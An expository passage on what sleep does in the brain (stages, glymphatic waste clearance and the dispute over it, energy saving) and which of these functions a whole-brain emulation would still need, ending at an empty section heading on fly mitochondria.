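# The functions of sleep and which of them a whole-brain emulation would need

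## Sleep, whole-brain emulation and how to sort the functions

Sleep is a state of rest that animals enter regularly. *Genetic sleep deprivation* (Bringmann, 2019) lists four signs that biologists use to recognize it, even in species whose brains look nothing like a human brain. The animal takes up a typical posture and moves little. It responds less to its surroundings. It can wake rapidly, unlike an animal in a coma. It makes up for lost sleep, usually by sleeping longer or more deeply. Even jellyfish and their relatives sleep by these signs, and biologists have no convincing example of a species that has a nervous system but never sleeps.

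Humans spend about a third of their lives asleep, and nobody has settled why. Scientists have credited sleep with clearing waste from the brain, saving energy, tuning the immune system, repairing cells, resetting the connections between neurons, storing memories and calming emotions. Fjell and Walhovd (2025), in *Sleep Patterns and Human Brain Health*, find no agreement on which of these is the main function, or on whether there is one.

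A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The technology is still theoretical for human brains. An emulation would keep a person's information processing without the living tissue, so we can ask which functions of sleep it would still need and which only the tissue needs.

In September 1999 a subscriber to the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, asked whether "an uploaded person" would need to sleep, "uploading" being an informal word for emulation. Joseph Sterlynne (1999), in *Re: Query: Sleep*, answered that nobody could be sure while the purpose of sleep remained unknown. Sterlynne suspected that some minds at or above the human level could do without sleep, since there is probably more than one way to meet a given processing requirement, but added that such minds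 might not closely resemble human ones. A mind built from scratch may well be able to do without sleep, but that is little evidence that a copy of a human mind could. Anders Sandberg, in *Re: Not sleeping*, a message to the same list, doubted that sleep would be easy to remove even from a biological brain, arguing that the brain uses it to encode the day's memories. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Sleep*, quoted a passage in which Robert Bradbury distinguished sleep's role in integrating experiences into what one knows from its role in biological maintenance and repair.

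Bradbury's division is still useful. It separates the housekeeping functions of sleep, which restore the brain or body as living tissue, from the computational functions, which change how the brain stores or processes information.

### A night of sleep

Human sleep comes in two kinds. In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the brain is about as active as in waking, the eyes dart, most other muscles go slack, and the sleeper often dreams vividly. The rest is non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep, which has three stages running from drowsiness (N1) through N2 to deep sleep (N3). The medical reference StatPearls describes a typical cycle as N1, N2, N3, N2 again and then REM. One cycle takes 90 to 110 minutes, and a night has four or five.

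N2 fills about 45 percent of the night, N3 and REM about 25 percent each, and N1 the remaining 5 percent. Sources differ slightly. *Seminar in Epileptology*, a review of brain-wave recordings, puts N3 at about 20 percent, and many researchers put NREM sleep as a whole at about 80 percent of an adult's sleep. Deep sleep (N3) dominates the early cycles, while REM periods lengthen from around ten minutes in the first cycle to as much as an hour in the last. Someone who gets up three hours early therefore loses mostly REM sleep and little deep sleep, which is one reason to consider their functions separately.

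Deep sleep is also called slow-wave sleep because of how it looks on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In waking and in REM sleep, neurons in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) fire out of step with one another, so their signals largely cancel and the EEG shows small, fast ripples. In NREM sleep, the same neurons alternate between firing for a few hundred milliseconds (an ON period) and falling silent together (an OFF period). *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells*, which reports recordings from the cortex and thalamus of mice, attributes the slow waves to this rough synchrony, because the electrode picks up one large, slow swing when many neurons switch on and off at nearly the same time.

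Slow-wave activity is the power of these swings in the band from about 0.5 to 4 cycles per second. It is the standard measure of sleep pressure, the drive to sleep that builds up during waking, because it rises the longer an animal stays awake and falls as it sleeps. Hauglund, Krone and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical firing dynamics during micro-arousals*, measured it in seven mice and found it lowest near the end of their daily rest phase, higher at the start of that phase, and highest after six hours of enforced waking. Researchers model sleep pressure with simple rising and falling curves.

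*Detection of neuronal OFF periods as low amplitude neural activity segments*, a methods paper, leaves open whether slow waves cause the benefits that follow NREM sleep or are only the measurable output of an underlying process. An emulation would have to produce slow waves if they cause the benefits, but it could omit them if they are a by-product, provided that the underlying process still ran.

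The whole brain also doesn't have to sleep at once. Some whales and birds enter NREM sleep with one half of the brain while the other half stays vigilant. Vyazovskiy, Olcese and colleagues (2011), in *Local sleep in awake rats*, recorded from rats that had been awake for a long time and found that cortical neurons briefly went silent, as they do in sleep, while the animals were still awake. So the neural activity that normally accompanies sleep can occur without sleep behavior, such as closed eyes and a limp body.

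### What an emulation copies

Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. Synaptic strength is how strongly one neuron's signal affects the next. At most synapses that excite the receiving neuron, the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate, and the strength depends largely on how many AMPA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, sit on the receiving side. Experience changes synapses, a process called plasticity. When a brain forms a new memory, some synapses strengthen and new ones grow, while others weaken or disappear. Much of what makes one person's brain different from another's therefore lies in the strengths of its synapses, which plasticity keeps changing.

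Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap on which most later discussion draws, describe the procedure: scan a particular brain in detail, and build from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They separate emulation from simulation, and the distinction has an exact form. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. The system changes by a rule f and produces its output by a rule g:

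x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule also matches f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states. A program that imitated a person's conversation could match O while working quite differently inside. An emulation has to match f, which includes whatever rules alter the synapses over a day and a night.

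The strict definition is too demanding for brains, which are noisy and probably chaotic, so two copies would soon diverge even with identical rules. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. They also allow it to omit some details, just as software that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and memory but usually not the electrical behavior of each component. They call the question of which brain properties are relevant enough to reproduce "a crucial issue", and sleep illustrates why.

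A faithful emulation here means one that works the way the original does, including how it learns and changes, and contains no deliberate edits. Its builders would not have to know what sleep is for. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders need to know the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts affect one another, and large-scale activity then emerges whether or not anybody understands it. Their roadmap also includes sleep in a test of success. An emulation reaches the third of the roadmap's levels if it can produce basic activity typical of the species, including a slow-wave sleep state or a waking state.

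A faithful emulation would therefore get sleepy and fall asleep by default, because the original did. Whether it needs sleep depends on what would go wrong if somebody edited the sleep out, cut it short or prevented it.

### Three questions for every function

Reviews commonly sort the theories of sleep into three groups, and Fjell and Walhovd's version is typical. In ecological theories, sleep fits an animal to its surroundings by keeping it still and safe when being awake is least useful. Evidence for these theories includes the range of sleep among mammals, from about two hours a day in African elephants to about twenty in some bats, which follows neither brain size nor cognitive ability. In restorative theories, the body and brain use sleep to repair themselves, recover energy and remove waste. In theories of neural reconfiguration, sleep actively helps adjust synapses, store memories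 and regulate emotion.

The grouping gives a first guess for an emulation. Predators and cold nights are no threat to software, restoration sounds like housekeeping, and reconfiguration sounds like computation. But it sorts theories by what they say sleep is good for in an animal, and some processes straddle the lines. Bringmann, whose own three groups differ slightly, places under cellular housekeeping a daily cycle in which chemical tags accumulate on the proteins of synapses during waking and come off during sleep. Those are changes to tissue. They may also be changes to synaptic strength, which an emulation has to represent. Three more specific questions do better:

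1. What quantity does sleep restore?
2. Does the emulation contain that quantity?
3. If so, can it be restored without an offline period?

A theory of sleep becomes definite when it names a quantity that changes during waking and is restored during sleep, such as the concentration of a waste protein between cells or the average strength of the synapses in a patch of cortex. "Rest" is too vague to count. Until a theory names such a quantity, there is nothing to look for in the emulation.

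Whether the emulation contains the quantity depends partly on how much detail its builders include. A model that tracks molecules contains more quantities than one that tracks only electrical signals and synapses, and a waste protein that the software does not represent cannot build up in it. But builders might leave out a substance and still copy its effects, for instance by scanning a tired brain and writing its sluggishness into the rules for its neurons. The emulation would then be sluggish with no way to recover, so the question has to cover the quantity's effects as well as the quantity itself.

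An offline period is time during which a brain or network is cut off from its usual inputs and tasks while it does internal work. Biologists give two reasons why sleep might have to be an offline period. Some processes may conflict, so that a circuit busy handling the outside world can't reliably reorganize itself at the same time. Others may run at separate times only because that makes better use of the body's limited energy. A conflict between processes could also occur in an emulation, because it arises from the processing itself, but saving the body's energy gives an emulation no reason to go offline. In *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025) ask a biological version of the emulation question, which is whether an animal can obtain core benefits of sleep while it stays awake. They take whales and birds that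 sleep with half the brain at a time as a sign that one way of doing this has already evolved.

Growth hormone is a simple test case. The body normally releases a large pulse of it during sleep, and people often cite this as evidence that sleep is for growth and repair. *Effect of sleep deprivation on overall 24 h growth-hormone secretion* (2000), a letter in *The Lancet*, reports that the pulse was blunted when adults went a night without sleep. Their bodies compensated by releasing more of the hormone during the following day, and the 24-hour total was similar to that of people who had slept.

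The candidate quantity is the amount of growth hormone released per day. A brain emulation would include it only if the builders also modeled the glands and the blood. They would have little reason to do so, apart from any effects the hormone has on the brain itself, because an emulation has no bones or muscles to grow. Even an emulation that included the hormone would not need an offline period for it, because people who go without sleep release about the same total while awake. On this evidence, a faithful emulation could drop this supposed function of sleep. However, the evidence comes from one brief report on adults and concerns only the daily total, so it does not rule out a separate benefit from having the pulse at night.

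### Functions, accompaniments and the harm of being kept awake

The growth-hormone pulse is also an example of something that merely happens during sleep. During sleep, body temperature falls, heart rate changes, and cells switch on genes for making and transporting molecules. Any of these might be a function of sleep or might only coincide with it. Bringmann points out that most theories started from processes that correlate with sleep, and that researchers have relied on sleep deprivation for evidence of cause.

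Rodents completely deprived of sleep lost weight, developed skin ulcers and blood poisoning, and eventually died. But nobody can keep an animal awake without intervening, and the usual methods stimulate its senses and arousal system against a growing drive to sleep, which sets off the hormonal stress response. *Sleep deprivation and stress*, a review of the problem, calls stress the main bias likely to affect such experiments. Sleepiness also makes the results harder to interpret. A sleep-deprived animal or person has lapses and "microsleeps" lasting moments, so poor performance on a memory test may mean that the memory failed to form or that the subject nodded off.

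Some laboratories now keep animals awake by disabling the neurons that switch sleep on, instead of prodding the animals. Bringmann reviewed this work in rodents, fish, flies and worms and found that the harm is typically milder than in older experiments, concluding that sleep may do less than those experiments suggested. This does not show that sleep is dispensable.

Bringmann expects that removing sleep completely by these methods would be fatal in many species, so researchers remove only part of it or remove it for a limited time. Losing only part of sleep would presumably do less harm whatever the method.

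An emulation kept awake could suffer because some function of sleep goes undone, because being kept awake is stressful, or because the drive to sleep keeps growing. A faithful copy would include the circuits for stress and sleepiness, so it could be exhausted and miserable after two days awake even if no waste had accumulated and nothing needed repair. Editing out the sleepiness could instead produce an emulation that felt fresh while an important process never ran.

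### What "safely" can mean

The claim that an emulation could safely drop a function may mean that the emulation would keep working, remain the same person, or fare no worse. The roadmap's levels of success help define the first two. An emulation keeps working if it still shows the full range of human behavior and can still learn, which is roughly level four. Remaining the same person roughly corresponds to level five, which also requires activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of that brain's memories and skills intact.

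People change all the time, so whether an emulation is still the same person should be judged by comparing it with what the original would have become after the same experiences. Suppose an edit stopped new memories from settling into long-term storage. The emulation might be indistinguishable from the original on the first day, but after a year it would have changed far less than the original. A test lasting an hour or a day would miss this difference, so any claim that a function is safe to drop should state the length of time it covers.

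Whether a person survives as an emulation is a further philosophical question. Sandberg and Bostrom list it, along with consciousness, at their sixth level, which they leave largely unexamined.

None of their levels measures how well the emulation's life goes. An emulation that was always sleepy could keep its job, memories and character and still be much worse off than one that slept. This last meaning of "safely" applies only if emulations have experiences that can go well or badly. Anyone unsure whether they do has a reason to be more careful about removing sleep than performance tests alone would suggest.

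## Clearing waste from the brain

Working neurons release proteins into the fluid around them, and some of these do harm if they accumulate. Beta-amyloid (amyloid for short) and tau get most of the attention because of their part in Alzheimer's disease, in which amyloid forms plaques between cells and tau forms tangles inside them. Lymphatic vessels drain surplus fluid and waste from most organs, but brain tissue has no ordinary lymphatic vessels and needs another way to remove both. For about a decade, the leading explanation of sleep was that it lets the brain flush out toxins, according to a Medical Xpress (2024) report on a challenge to that idea. Researchers now disagree about whether sleep speeds up or slows down waste removal.

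### The proposed route

The glymphatic system is the proposed route by which fluid flows along blood vessels and through brain tissue, carrying waste away. The name joins "lymphatic" to "glia", the cells that support neurons. The fluid is cerebrospinal fluid (CSF), which fills the chambers inside the brain and bathes its outer surface. La, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The glymphatic–lymphatic axis*, a review, set out the route in five stages:

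1. CSF flows from the brain's surface into the narrow spaces around the arteries that run down into the tissue.
2. It crosses into the tissue itself. Glial cells called astrocytes wrap the vessels with flattened "endfeet", and water passes through these partly by way of a channel called aquaporin-4.
3. It mixes with the fluid between the cells and moves through the tissue, taking dissolved waste with it.
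4. It enters the spaces around the veins.
5. It returns to the brain's surface and drains from there into lymphatic vessels outside the brain.

Researchers have questioned each stage. Aquaporin-4 lets water through but not proteins, so it can help clear waste only indirectly. *Aquaporin-4-dependent glymphatic solute transport in the rodent brain* pools evidence from five laboratories that mice lacking the channel take up less of a tracer (a substance that researchers inject and follow) from their CSF. The reduction was partial, and an earlier report had found no reduction. Hladky and Barrand (2022), in *The glymphatic hypothesis*, find good evidence that dissolved substances both enter and leave along the arteries, which fits poorly with a one-way circuit from arteries to veins.

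The biggest disagreement is over what moves the waste in stage 3. In the original hypothesis, a current of fluid sweeps it along. The alternative is diffusion, in which molecules spread out through their own random motion. A current could speed up at night if something pumped it harder, but sleep could do much less to speed up diffusion.

In *Norepinephrine-mediated slow vasomotion drives glymphatic clearance during sleep*, Hauglund and colleagues (2025) proposed that, in mice, noradrenaline drives the pumping of CSF through the sleeping brain. Noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) helps keep the brain alert and comes largely from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells. During NREM sleep, its level rises and falls in slow waves. Blood vessels tighten and relax in response, and CSF flows in as the volume of blood in the brain falls and out as it rises. The brain cleared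 more waste when the waves were more frequent. The sleeping pill zolpidem suppressed both the waves and the flow of CSF, so a drugged mouse may sleep without getting the full benefit of this pumping.

These waves are much slower than the slow waves of the EEG. *Sleep Alters the Velocity of Physiological Brain Pulsations in Humans*, an imaging study, associates them with vessel movements that occur about once every 50 seconds. It also reports that CSF flowed 21 percent faster through people's brain tissue during sleep.

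### Two mouse experiments with opposite results

The link to sleep goes back to *Sleep drives metabolite clearance from the adult brain* (Xie and colleagues, 2013), from the laboratory of Maiken Nedergaard, the hypothesis's leading proponent. Xie and colleagues measured how the ion tetramethylammonium spread through the brains of live mice. The ion stays mostly outside cells, so its spread shows how much space lies between them. That space grew by about 60 percent in natural sleep and under anesthesia. *The glymphatic system*, a later review, gives the experiment's figures as 13 to 15 percent of the tissue in waking mice and 22 to 24 percent in sleeping ones.

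Xie and colleagues also put tracers into the CSF and used a microscope to watch them enter the cortex. Over the first half hour, 95 percent less tracer entered when a mouse was awake than when the same mouse was asleep. Amyloid left the brain about twice as fast in sleep, according to the summary in *Theoretical analysis of wake/sleep changes in brain solute transport*. The experiment seemed to show that sleep serves to clear waste, with wider channels letting in more fluid and the extra fluid washing out more waste.

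Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, questioned a step in that reasoning. If a patch of cortex holds more dye during sleep, the dye may be arriving faster or leaving more slowly. They therefore injected dye directly into the caudate putamen, a region deep in the brain, rather than into the CSF, and tracked it with an optical fiber about 3 millimeters away in the frontal cortex.

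In their first experiment, Miao and colleagues let a fairly large dye molecule spread through the brain, bleached the dye around the tip of the fiber with bright light, and timed the return of unbleached dye from the surrounding tissue. The diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly a substance spreads, averaged 32 square micrometers per second. It did not differ measurably between waking, sleep and sedation, although the method would have detected a difference of about 35 percent. This result conflicts less than it might seem to with the 2013 experiment, in which Xie and colleagues found more space between the cells but no change in how winding the paths through it were. The diffusion coefficient depends on the winding. The result is harder to reconcile with a strong nightly current, since Miao and colleagues estimate that they would have noticed a change in flow of more than half a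 micrometer per second.

The second experiment measured clearance, using a smaller dye that moves freely between cells. From the rate of diffusion, Miao and colleagues calculated how much dye should reach the cortex if none left the brain. The shortfall in the amount that did arrive gave the clearance, which they fitted with a simple curve:

fraction cleared by time t = t / (t + τ)

Here τ is the time it takes to clear half the dye. When the dye peaked in the cortex, two to three hours after the injection, mice that had received only salt water had cleared 70 to 80 percent of it. In sleeping or anesthetized mice, about half remained, according to the research news site Alzforum. If the peak came at 2.5 hours, the formula gives a τ of about 50 minutes for 75 percent clearance and 2.5 hours for 50 percent, so sleep roughly tripled τ. Among mice killed three or five hours after the injection,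 those that had been asleep also had more dye in their brains. Clearance was slightly lower in deeper sleep, as measured by slow-wave activity, though the correlation was weak.

### The dispute

Nedergaard told The Transmitter in *New method reignites controversy over brain clearance during sleep* that the dye study was "extremely poorly done". On 11 March 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a formal critique, *A curious concept of CNS clearance*, with a reply by Franks and Wisden (2025), who had led the study. The two sides had by then been arguing in public for ten months.

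Jonathan Kipnis, an immunologist at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that a needle damages the brain and that injected fluid raises the pressure inside it. Kipnis and Benjamin Plog added on Alzforum that 10 microliters is far more than researchers usually inject. Miao and colleagues used that volume in the diffusion experiment, but in the clearance experiment they injected half a microliter over ten minutes, at least a week after surgery. They also tested each mouse both asleep and awake, so damage alone would not explain the difference unless it had more effect in one state than in the other.

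Nedergaard objected that the mice had been awake for five hours before their recorded sleep, which made it recovery sleep rather than natural sleep. That's true, but recovery sleep is unusually rich in slow waves, so under the glymphatic hypothesis it should clear waste especially well. The comparison with waking is more open to criticism, because the researchers recorded the waking state while keeping the mice awake.

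Nedergaard also objected that measurements inside the brain can't show that anything has left it, since it may only have moved to another part of the brain. The brain slices partly address this objection, because they covered much of the brain and contained less dye overall after a period awake.

The groups may also have started with different amounts of dye, which is a more serious problem. Plog and Kipnis pointed out that nobody had measured the dye at time zero to check. If less of it entered the tissue of waking mice, they would appear to have cleared more. *Glymphatic clearance is enhanced during sleep* (2024) makes a related argument from new measurements with MRI, another kind of scan and optical fibers. It reports that less tracer enters the brain in waking animals, that states can be compared only after adjusting for the dose, and that clearance is higher during sleep. Miao and colleagues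 also discarded recordings that fitted their theoretical curves poorly and mostly knew which condition they were analyzing, either of which can bias a result.

Others found the study convincing. Alan Verkman, of the University of California, San Francisco, told Alzforum that the data "strongly refute" the glymphatic mechanism. A group that had earlier put tracers into the CSF of mice commented there that its mice had also cleared them faster when awake. *Contrast Agent Clearance Dynamics and Diffusion in the Mouse Brain*, an MRI study, found a pattern that fits diffusion between brain tissue and CSF. Nedergaard's laboratory has kept defending its methods. Tong, Newbold and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced glymphatic CSF tracer influx during α2-adrenergic agonist anesthesia*, showed that much more tracer entered the brain under one anesthetic mixture than under another, whether the tracer was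 injected quickly or slowly. This result supports the use of CSF tracers, but the study compared two anesthetics, not sleep with waking, and it concerns what enters the brain more than what leaves.

An injected dye may also clear differently from real waste. In the brain, enzymes break down amyloid, glial cells swallow it, and transporters carry it across the walls of blood vessels. A team led by Chayama bred mice whose neurons make a fluorescent protein. *Central nervous system lymphatic network* reports that the protein left through nearby exits, including the bone marrow of the skull, that tracers in the CSF largely miss. Sleep could slow the clearance of a small dye yet speed the clearance of amyloid.

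### Evidence from people

Nobody can inject dye into the brain tissue of healthy volunteers, so most human studies measure amyloid and tau in CSF or blood. These levels depend on how fast neurons release the proteins as well as on how fast the brain removes them. If C is the concentration in the fluid between cells, P the rate of release and k the fraction removed per hour, then

dC/dt = P − kC

and C settles at P/k. A fall of 5 percent in P and a rise of about 5 percent in k both lower C by about 5 percent. Neurons release amyloid and tau when they signal to one another, and the brain as a whole is less active in deep sleep, so a drop in release could easily pass for a nightly flush.

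Lyckenvik, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep reduces CSF concentrations of beta-amyloid and tau*, took cerebrospinal fluid (CSF) from the lower backs of 12 healthy adults aged 20 to 40 on three occasions at least four weeks apart: on the morning after a night's sleep, on the morning after a night without sleep, and on an afternoon after a normal night. Amyloid was about 5 percent lower and tau about 10 percent lower after sleep than after the sleepless night. Two other proteins, one a marker of damage to neurons and the other of activity in astrocytes, did not change. If sleep cleared proteins generally, those two should have fallen as well, so Lyckenvik and colleagues suspect that sleep helps particular proteins reach the transporters that remove them. They acknowledge that neurons may instead have released less amyloid and tau.

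The volunteers had been awake about 14 hours longer at the end of the sleepless night than when their afternoon samples were taken, yet their amyloid and tau were not significantly higher. Concentrations apparently rise for part of the day and then level off, as the equation predicts for a steady rate of release. With 12 people, the study could have missed a small further rise, but it gives no sign that waste keeps accumulating for as long as a person stays awake.

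The evidence for changes in release is more direct. *Alzheimer's disease as a multilevel pathological network* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers repeatedly drew CSF from eight people and used a model to estimate amyloid production and removal separately. Losing a night's sleep raised estimated production but did not significantly change the turnover rate.

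A harmless tracer avoids this difficulty, because the brain doesn't make any. Vinje and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain solute transport quantified by glymphatic MRI-informed biophysics*, analyzed MRI scans of 24 people who had received a tracer in their CSF, seven of whom stayed awake for the first 24 hours. Those seven and the rest had similar amounts of tracer in the brain over the first six hours. After 48 hours, the sleep-deprived group had about 50 percent more tracer left in the brain (0.088 against 0.057 millimoles). This is the best human evidence that sleep helps the brain remove things, but only seven people were sleep-deprived, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0495).

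The largest of these trials, reported in *The glymphatic system clears amyloid beta and tau from brain to plasma* (Iliff, Elbert and colleagues, 2024), studied the blood of 39 healthy adults aged 49 to 66 in Florida and Seattle. Each was to spend one night asleep in the laboratory and one night awake, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The researchers drew blood at seven in the evening and seven in the morning. An in-ear device recorded brain waves, heart rate and electrical resistance through the head, from which the researchers inferred how strongly brain tissue resists the flow of fluid. Four authors, including Paul Dagum, who led the work, belong to the company Applied Cognition. Two more belong to C2N Diagnostics, whose tests measured the proteins.

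*The glymphatic system clears amyloid beta and tau from brain to plasma* tests the idea that if sleep moves more amyloid and tau out of the brain, more should turn up in the blood by morning. Changes in tissue resistance, heart rate and slow-wave activity predicted the overnight changes in one form of amyloid and three forms of tau. A later version of the paper adds that clearance influenced morning levels more than release did after sleep, while release had the larger influence after a night awake.

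This is hard to interpret because the trial treats a high level in the blood as a sign of good clearance, but it could also mean that neurons released more of the protein or that the rest of the body removed less of it. The trial used a statistical model to try to separate these explanations, but nobody measured the flow out of the brain itself. Blood studies also disagree about whether better sleep goes with higher or lower levels. In *Associations Between Biomarkers of Alzheimer's Disease and Sleep*, Sauter, Dorn and colleagues (2026) followed 40 adults aged 55 to 75 through a night in the laboratory, and those who spent more of it awake had more tau in their blood the next morning. The study was exploratory and tested many correlations, so some may be chance. Still, if high morning tau were a sign of good clearance, this result would imply that lying awake had helped these people clear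 it.

It is also unclear whether a small nightly difference adds up. Jurgen Claassen's group in the Netherlands reported in 2014 that one sleepless night slowed the clearance of amyloid. The group later examined harbor pilots whose work had disrupted their sleep for about 20 years and found no evidence of extra amyloid in their brains. Claassen told Alzforum that researchers still don't know enough to say whether sleep has an important role in clearance.

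### What an emulation would have to clear

Sleep is supposed to restore the concentration of waste in the fluid between cells. Both sides can accept that description, since they disagree only about whether sleep raises or lowers it. An emulation that represents only electrical signals and synapses has no such waste to clear, whichever side is right. Its neurons release no amyloid when they fire, and the computers running it get rid of heat and worn-out parts whether or not the emulated person sleeps.

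The scan could still carry the effects of waste into such an emulation, just as it could carry over a tired brain's sluggishness. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which extracts containing amyloid, taken from the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's disease, blocked the strengthening of synapses in slices of mouse brain. An emulation whose learning rules came from tissue affected in this way would learn poorly however much it slept, unless its builders corrected the rules. In a healthy person, the time of the scan probably makes little difference to these effects, because a whole night without sleep changed amyloid by only about 5 percent in Lyckenvik's volunteers. Clearing the waste would not restore synapses that disease had already destroyed.

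A very detailed model might include the chemistry of the fluid between cells, with neurons that release amyloid and tau as they fire. It would then need a way to remove these proteins. If the builders left that out, k in the equation above would be zero and the concentration would keep rising, whether or not the emulation slept. If they copied the brain's own removal processes, an emulation that never slept would probably settle at a somewhat higher level of waste than one that slept. The level would instead be lower if Miao and colleagues are right and their result extends to amyloid. Even a modest difference might matter over simulated decades, since these proteins clump more readily at higher concentrations.

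None of this would require an emulation to spend time offline. Waking mice cleared more than two-thirds of the dye within three hours in Miao's experiment. Even if Xie and colleagues are right that sleep clears waste better, the advantage seems to depend on noradrenaline rather than on sleep itself. *The Glymphatic System in Traumatic Brain Injury, Subarachnoid Hemorrhage, and Neurodegeneration* reports that when they blocked noradrenaline's receptors in waking mice, the space between cells widened much as it does in sleep and more CSF flowed in. An animal can't easily suppress noradrenaline while awake, because it also helps to keep the animal alert. In an emulation, somebody could raise the removal rate for amyloid and tau without changing noradrenaline, or simply hold both proteins at their morning level. The emulation would then no longer be strictly faithful, but the edit would be narrow,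 leaving the synapses and the rules for changing them as they were.

The change in the space between cells is harder to leave out of an emulation than the waste is. If that space really grows by 60 percent in sleep, the concentration of anything dissolved in it falls by nearly 40 percent until the brain adds or removes some. That applies to the ions and chemical signals that neurons respond to as well as to waste. A model detailed enough to track those ions and signals would have to include the widening, or at least its effects on how neurons fire, even if it left out all the amyloid.

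## Saving energy and protecting mitochondria

An animal burns less fuel asleep than awake, so saving energy is an obvious possible reason for sleep. Researchers have made four separate claims about energy: sleep lowers an animal's total energy use, frees energy for repair and growth, refills the brain's stores of fuel, and keeps the animal still when activity would not be worthwhile. A more recent proposal concerns the damage that cells do to themselves as they produce energy. Experiments in fruit flies give it much better evidence of cause and effect than the older claims have.

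### How much energy a night's sleep saves

Christopher Jung, Kenneth Wright and colleagues at the University of Colorado measured how much energy sleep saves people (*Energy expenditure during sleep, sleep deprivation and sleep following sleep deprivation*, 2011). Seven healthy young adults lived for three days in a sealed room, where the researchers calculated their energy use from the gases they breathed in and out. The volunteers slept on the first night, stayed awake through the second and slept again on the third. They used about 32 percent more energy on the sleepless night than on the first, which raised their total for those 24 hours by about 7 percent.

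Eight hours of sleep saved about 135 kilocalories compared with eight hours awake, according to Scott in *Calorie-wise, sleepless nights resemble long walks*, a university news report. That is slightly less than a person uses walking two miles. The volunteers had to stay in bed and spent the sleepless night reading, talking and watching films, so a more active night would probably have used more energy.

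The saving shrinks over a longer period. In the 24 hours that ended with recovery sleep, the volunteers used about 5 percent less energy than at the start, so the lost night raised their total use by only about 2 percent of a day's energy. In *Effect of shortened sleep on energy expenditure, core body temperature, and appetite*, people used about 13 percent more energy between midnight and seven when they slept 3.5 hours instead of 7, but their totals over 48 hours did not differ significantly. *Interacting epidemics*, a review of sleep loss and obesity, cites two groups who found that people used 5 percent less energy at rest and 20 percent less after meals on the day after a sleepless night.

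Critics find these savings too small to explain why humans sleep. Eight hours of sleep saves 135 kilocalories more than lying awake in bed, and a sleeper can't eat, mate or watch for predators during that time. An animal that only needed to save energy could keep still while awake and give up just those 135 kilocalories. Wright has also asked why humans don't save more.

Small animals have more to gain from the energy sleep saves, because they burn energy faster for their size. In *Depriving Mice of Sleep also Deprives of Food*, mice lost 5 percent of their body weight when researchers kept them awake, even though they ate as much as usual. Some of that loss may reflect stress or extra movement, but the energy saved could still matter a good deal to a mouse even if it hardly matters to a person.

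### Where the saved energy may go

Wright answers that the body uses some of the saved energy for other work. Scott lists immune function, strengthening connections between neurons, and making and releasing hormones as possible uses. If so, the fall in total energy use understates the benefit, because the body is doing work at night that it would otherwise have to do by day.

Whole-body measurements can't test this idea, because it is consistent with either a small or a large energy saving. Supporting it requires evidence that the energy-intensive jobs run mostly during sleep. *Astrocytes at the heart of sleep* (Bellier, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reviews one relevant experiment, on mouse astrocytes. It found 55 genes that were more active in sleep, including genes that help cells make and break down proteins, and 396 that were more active in waking, many of them for building the cells'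 internal skeleton and the material between cells. Gene counts don't measure energy use, but astrocytes, at least, seem to do a lot of building while the animal is awake.

### Refilling the brain's fuel stores

Cells get energy by breaking down a molecule called ATP, which they then rebuild. The brain also keeps a small reserve of glycogen, a storage form of glucose, in its astrocytes. In 1995 Benington and Heller proposed that waking drains the brain's energy reserves and that sleep restores them. This would also explain sleepiness, because adenosine, which can form when ATP breaks down, makes animals sleepy.

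The brain takes up more glucose in waking than in sleep, but this doesn't necessarily deplete its energy stores, and measurements often show ATP rising during waking. Sarnataro (2025) notes in the review *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep* that ATP in the excitatory neurons of the mouse cortex rises when the animal wakes up. In a group of neurons deep in the brain that help control sleep and energy balance, the ATP concentration was about 4 to 5 millimolar in rested mice and 5 to 6 in sleep-deprived ones.

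Running out of ready fuel does not fully explain why a brain gets tired, partly because the fuel supply responds to demand. Astrocytes break glucose down into lactate and pass it to neurons, which use it to make ATP, and lactate in the cortex rises quickly on waking. But *The mitochondrial theory of sleep* (Pandi-Perumal, Paul and colleagues, 2026) lists ATP depletion among the effects of sleep loss, and glycogen could run low even while ATP stays high.

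### Staying still when activity does not pay

Jerome Siegel, a sleep researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the best-known defender of the ecological view, which holds that sleep is "adaptive inactivity". On this view, sleep benefits an animal by keeping it from danger and wasted effort, and would do so even if nothing in the brain needed restoring.

The main evidence is the wide variation in how long mammals sleep, from elephants to bats. Fjell and Walhovd add that humans sleep the least of all primates despite having by far the largest brains. Animals of the same species sleep different amounts in different seasons, and they sleep much more in captivity than in the wild without any obvious gain in alertness or health. Killer whales go without sleep for long stretches during early development and migration. This much variation is hard to explain by a fixed need for brain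 repair.

However, inactivity alone doesn't explain why animals make up for lost sleep. If the only benefit of last night's sleep was staying out of danger, sleeping longer today can't recover it. Inactivity also doesn't explain why sleep varies in depth. Fjell and Walhovd describe a rival theory that human ancestors, under threat on the ground, evolved shorter and more intense sleep that met the same need in less time. That theory only makes sense if sleep meets a need. Adaptive inactivity may explain when and how long a species can safely sleep, while something else explains why it can't skip sleep.

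### An electron leak in the fly brain

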